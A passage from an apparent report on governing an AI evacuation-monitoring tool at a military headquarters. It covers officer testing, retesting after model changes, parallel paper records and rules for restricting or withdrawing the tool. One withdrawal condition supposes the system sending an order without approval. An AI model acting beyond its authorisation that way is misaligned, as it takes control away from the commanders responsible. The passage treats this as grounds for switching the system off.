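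The trial's episodes would make a good examination for officers who use an evacuation monitor, even though it is not a weapon. The examiner should mark officers' responses to correct and incorrect recommendations separately. Otherwise, an officer who sees ten recommendations, three of them wrong, can score 70% by accepting them all. If the model changes every few months, an annual certificate would be too infrequent, so a new model should trigger at least a short retest.

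Headquarters will need help with this work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon's AI office to fund data and evaluation teams at the major commands. They also recommend putting new tools into command centres during real operations, to build experience and give engineers feedback. A headquarters can do this and still test a tool before relying on it. The monitor can run during a real operation while the staff continues to rely on its paper table, and an analyst can compare the two afterwards.

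### Rules for use, restriction and withdrawal

A headquarters should write these rules before an operation, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. For the evacuation, they might look like this:

| Status | Conditions | What the staff does |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model, data sources and type of operation match the trial, and a qualified officer is on watch | Handles warnings as it did in the trial |
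| Restrict | The model or a data source has changed and nobody has rerun the fixed cases, false alarms run at twice the trial's rate for two days, or the system misses two of the last five failures | Checks every warning against its source and treats the paper table as the main record |
| Withdraw | The system misses three of the last five failures, somebody has tampered with it, or it sends an order without approval | Switches it off and works from paper |

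The thresholds for missed failures allow for bad luck. If the system catches 90% of failures on average, it will miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time, so two misses alone don't justify withdrawing it. It will miss three or more less than 1% of the time.

Any watch officer should be able to restrict or withdraw the system at once, but only the commander should restore it, after the staff has rerun the fixed cases. The approval needs an owner and an expiry date, such as the end of Day 10. The staff also has to update the paper table at every change of watch. If the staff switches the monitor off on the morning of Day 4 but last updated the table on the morning of Day 1, officers will plan to move 6,000 people when only 4,200 are left.
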